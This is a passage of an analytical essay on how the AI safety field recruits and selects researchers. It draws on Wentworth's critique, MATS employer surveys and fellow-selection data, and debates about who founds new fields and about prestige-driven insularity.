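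A physics postdoc has usually got through school exams, a demanding degree, a doctorate and a competitive job market. If academic selection removed original people, very few should be left by that stage. Wentworth evidently doesn't think it removes them, and the evidence on mathematics scores and later patents supports him. His own evidence about physicists is weaker. He relies on his experience of people such as those at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and physicists who choose to attend such a conference are probably not typical.

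### Replies to Wentworth

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for several months, disputed his account of where recruits come from. Only about 20 percent of its scholars over roughly four programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In its latest round at the time, personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X, introductory courses, the forum LessWrong, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and, in sixth place, student groups. MATS reported that 48 percent of the 63 scholars in an earlier programme were studying for a degree at some level and 10 percent already had a PhD.

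These figures show that Wentworth was wrong about MATS, but they don't fully establish where people first encounter the field. A software engineer who applies on a friend's recommendation may have met that friend in a student group five years earlier. To find out, recruiters would need to ask applicants how they first heard of AI safety as well as what prompted them to apply.

Later reviewers of Wentworth's essay disagreed about its value. One found the description of flinching insightful and agreed that the recruiting pipeline was a problem. But this reviewer thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution. Another said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. A third dismissed the proposal to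 recruit cleverer people as neither interesting nor insightful.

Others accept that the field is missing a certain kind of person but think Wentworth has misdescribed them. One view is that the central problems require good judgement about what makes sense, the ability to form new concepts, and above all a willingness to stay confused for a long time, more than they require the abilities of a physics postdoc. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up many times. Someone doing such work has to be driven enough to resist financial and social pressure for years without much to show for it.

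This view may suffer from survivorship bias. We know about Einstein's ten years because they led to relativity, but many others must have spent as long obsessed with ideas that led nowhere. If so, obsession could be common among great scientists and still be a poor reason to fund someone. These scientists were also less isolated than the story suggests. Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters and Darwin at least 7,591, though nobody in the discussion knew how many were about science.

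A funder would also struggle to tell a patient original thinker from someone who is stuck. One suggestion was to prefer people who can either support themselves or find a way to make their progress visible. Preferring people who can support themselves would favour those with savings or rich parents, which is one of the objections to recruiting from elite universities.

### What employers want

MATS also asks employers which kinds of researcher they need. For the 2024 survey, Kidd, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, reports 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. MATS sorts people into three types:

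- Connectors create new research agendas or paradigms.
- Iterators carry out experiments quickly within an existing agenda.
- Amplifiers manage projects and help other researchers do their work.

MATS ranked the demand for these types, and for machine learning engineers, as follows:

| Employer in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
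| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Nobody's first choice was a Connector, the type closest to the original people the critics have in mind. According to the write-up of the later survey, most organisations start with one Connector who has an agenda, and everyone else works on it. A new organisation may therefore be founded by a Connector and never need to advertise for one.

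Hiring preferences had begun to change by the end of 2025, when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more routine experimental work. That fits the earlier result that agents improved benchmark scores with little help from experienced researchers. The large companies increasingly want a mixture of the two types, or Iterators with exceptional "research taste", the ability to choose promising problems and judge what to do next without constant guidance.

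These forecasts could easily be wrong. When a reader asked how well the 2024 survey's predictions had held up, the follow-up survey's author replied that MATS had not formally checked. Employers also have an interest in filling their own vacancies. A research agenda that nobody has thought of yet has no vacancies, so a survey of employers will tend to understate the need for people who create agendas. MATS acknowledges this and suggests that producing agenda-setters may be worth more to the field as a whole than producing people to work for them.

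The main shortage in 2025 was senior researchers with time to supervise others. Employers who can't train newcomers want people who can work independently from the start, so they rely more on references from researchers they trust than on credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

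This suggests that attending a famous university isn't enough to get someone into AI safety. But that doesn't help unconventional people much, because they first have to persuade a well-known researcher to work with them. Someone at an obscure university with an unfashionable idea may find that harder than a Harvard student does. Fellowships give newcomers a chance to earn a reference from such a researcher, so how they select fellows matters a great deal.

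Employers also told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Deresiewicz draws nearly the same distinction between original minds and hoop-jumpers. Some employers suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Such trials would identify people who work badly but would presumably be even worse than three-month projects at showing who can choose a good problem.

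### How MATS chooses its fellows

The most detailed evidence on selection is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that seems to use the programme's own records. It isn't clear whether MATS endorses it, so its figures are provisional. It reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 (5.5 percent) received offers. A language model screened the applications and graded those that met a minimum standard. Roughly 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who made the final choice.

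For experimental research, the language model's grades produced a composite score:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,(\text{research}) + 0.35\,(\text{technical}) + 0.15\,(\text{soft skills})$$

The programme multiplied the research grade by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the work they applied for, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if from a distant one. Someone from a distant field with equal grades on all three parts would lose 20 percent of their total score. That makes sense if mentors need people who can start quickly. But Shi and Evans found that surprising advances often come from people who work on problems outside their own field, and this rule makes it harder for them to get in.

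A companion analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, bears on whether the score identifies good researchers. It covers three earlier programmes in which mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Application features explained 8 percent of the variation in these ratings in the first programme, 34 percent in the second and 26 percent in the third. The analysis gives the share as less than 25 percent, but two of its own figures are higher. Each calculation covered only 55 to 67 people, and the two later ones used at least seven features. In groups that small, seven meaningless features would explain 11 to 13 percent of the variation by chance, so the real figures are probably lower.

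The application features included level of education but not university attended, so the analysis can't show whether Harvard graduates did better. None of the four ratings measured originality, and mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. A fellow who doubted the field's assumptions might have lost marks for commitment to the mission.

The main analysis found that applicants to three programmes were more likely to get in if they scored higher on a commercial coding test. A randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among those who got in, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

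That may be right, but Berkson's paradox could produce the same pattern. Suppose a programme admits the top 5 percent of applicants on an overall judgement that correlates at 0.5 with later performance and at 0.4 with the coding test. A successful applicant would then outscore an unsuccessful one on the test about 74 percent of the time, which is in the middle of the reported range. If the test correlated with later performance at 0.2 among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.03. The test would therefore look worthless among fellows even though it was useful for choosing among applicants.

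MATS has also tried to test research taste directly, by asking applicants to evaluate an imaginary line of research. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants took the exercise. Mentors wanted 47 percent of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 percent of those whose answers fell below them. The test predicted whom mentors would want about as well as the composite score did, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.03). So the exercise seems to measure something that grades for research experience and technical skill don't.

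The analysis does not show that the exercise finds original researchers. Mentors may choose people who don't go on to do good work, and mentors who knew the exercise results may have been influenced by them. The fellows had only just started when the analysis appeared, so it had no ratings of their work. MATS could fairly easily check later whether the fellows with the best answers also chose better problems.

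Experienced researchers also find it hard to judge newcomers. In one exercise, a senior researcher looked back over 60 junior researchers and compared how promising each had first seemed with a later assessment. On a ten-point scale, the average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. Of the two who turned out best, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. With only two people this could be luck, and memory may have influenced the early ratings, but a recruiter who took only the most promising newcomers would have missed at least one of them.

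Other programmes offer less evidence. An evaluator who audited 17 of them in 2026, including MATS and Anthropic Fellows, found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people it had rejected. She proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, much as Dasgupta and colleagues did in Delhi. Most programmes are too small to do this alone, but several could pool their data. Even then, the comparison would provide little evidence about the few exceptional fellows who, according to people who run such programmes, produce much of the benefit.

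A more ambitious proposal is to admit some fellows at random. Someone at MATS objected to this because mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and because the field may have only a few years before AI becomes extremely powerful. Neither reason applies to looking up what became of past applicants. If programmes also recorded which universities those applicants attended, they could answer the question that Rethink Priorities could only guess at.

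### Who founds new fields

Critics of elite recruiting often point to founders who bypassed the usual institutions. A famous example in AI safety is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who didn't attend high school or college. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and many prominent researchers credit his writing with drawing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But the same article credits two professors, Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, with bringing the subject to mainstream researchers.

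Two people in AI safety have argued about who usually founds new research fields. One wondered why nobody with an academic reputation had started AI safety. Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, had published an influential warning about superhuman intelligence in 1993, yet the people who started the field were barely adults. The other found this unsurprising, because young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields. He thought older researchers are too attached to existing paradigms and have more to lose. The first replied that established researchers had founded every comparable field that came to mind, including cryptography and the theory of computation.

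Three of the examples in that debate show why it is hard to settle:

| Field | Established founders | Young or unestablished founders |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of computation | Alonzo Church, who taught mathematics at Princeton | Alan Turing, in his early twenties at Cambridge |
| Public-key cryptography | Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford | Whitfield Diffie, a researcher without a doctorate; Ralph Merkle, who began his work as an undergraduate project |
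| Algorithmic information theory (which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program) | Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading Soviet mathematician | Ray Solomonoff, who worked largely on his own; Gregory Chaitin, still in his teens |

Each side can claim all three fields by choosing which names to mention. The argument is also about age and status, which have little to do with elite selection. Turing was young but had studied at Cambridge, and Diffie had no doctorate but did have a degree from MIT, so both could be counted as outsiders or as members of the elite pool. A recruiter who wanted more people like them might do well to look for unpublished students at famous universities.

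Like the list of Thiel's famous alumni, lists of successful dropouts lack a base rate. Nobody has counted the people without degrees who tried to found an AI safety organisation and failed, so we can't tell whether skipping college helped the ones who succeeded. Their success shows that a founder can manage without a degree, which is a good reason not to require one.

If nobody can identify such people in advance, a field might do better to encourage many of them, as investors back many start-ups hoping that one will do extremely well. Some people in alignment think this is already why the field is so welcoming to newcomers. The approach is reasonable for small grants, where a failure costs only money. It works less well for mentoring, because senior researchers' time is the field's scarcest resource and each mentor can take only a few people at once.

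### Prestige and insularity

Recruits can also start to conform after they join. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from one of the field's largest donors, describes a community whose members often work, live and socialise together, mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A small number of donors with ties to effective altruism fund much of the research outside companies and universities. Alex Altair, who runs the research group Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked why researchers outside universities rarely publish through the usual academic channels. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

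Transformer's main example of the result is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for this research misguided and attributes that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language processing researchers complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream academic work.

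If Hendrycks is right, researchers are adjusting their choices to please funders and colleagues, which would be hard to blame on their universities. But a method's popularity alone doesn't prove conformity, since many people might independently decide that it looks promising. According to the same article, Google DeepMind had just scaled back some of its interpretability work, so at least one large employer was willing to move away from a popular idea.

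Growing prestige could make this worse by changing who wants to join. Krueger says that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Anyone who worked on it then had to put up with colleagues' doubts, which probably kept out people who care a lot about approval. Universities now find that the subject is very popular with students, and a place at MATS is nearly as hard to get as one at Harvard. A student who would once have applied to McKinsey because everyone else was applying might now apply to MATS for the same reason.

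Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. *AI safety undervalues founders* gives a lower growth rate of 1.8 times a year, or just under sixfold over three years. It also says that the number of working researchers grows by a factor of only 1.25 a year. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher doubles in about two years. Programmes will have to reject more and more people, and the quickest way to do that is to rely on credentials.

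*Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* makes this complaint. Its author said it was aimed at companies and programmes that recruit people who look impressive over people likely to solve alignment. The author later partly retracted it after deciding that this happened less often than the title implied. On the revised view, organisations do hire unusual people who do well, but boast about them less than about recruits with famous credentials. If so, organisations may be unintentionally discouraging unconventional applicants, and they could easily fix this by publicising a wider range of their hires.

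The mentors' ratings in the unsigned MATS analysis are the only figures that come close to testing whether prestige has changed who joins. Over four programmes before summer 2026, fellows' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. This is slight evidence against the idea that an influx of credential-seekers has lowered the quality of fellows. But mentors may compare fellows with others in the same group, which would keep the average about the same whoever joined. Competence and commitment also raise a fellow's rating, and ambitious conformists can have plenty of both.
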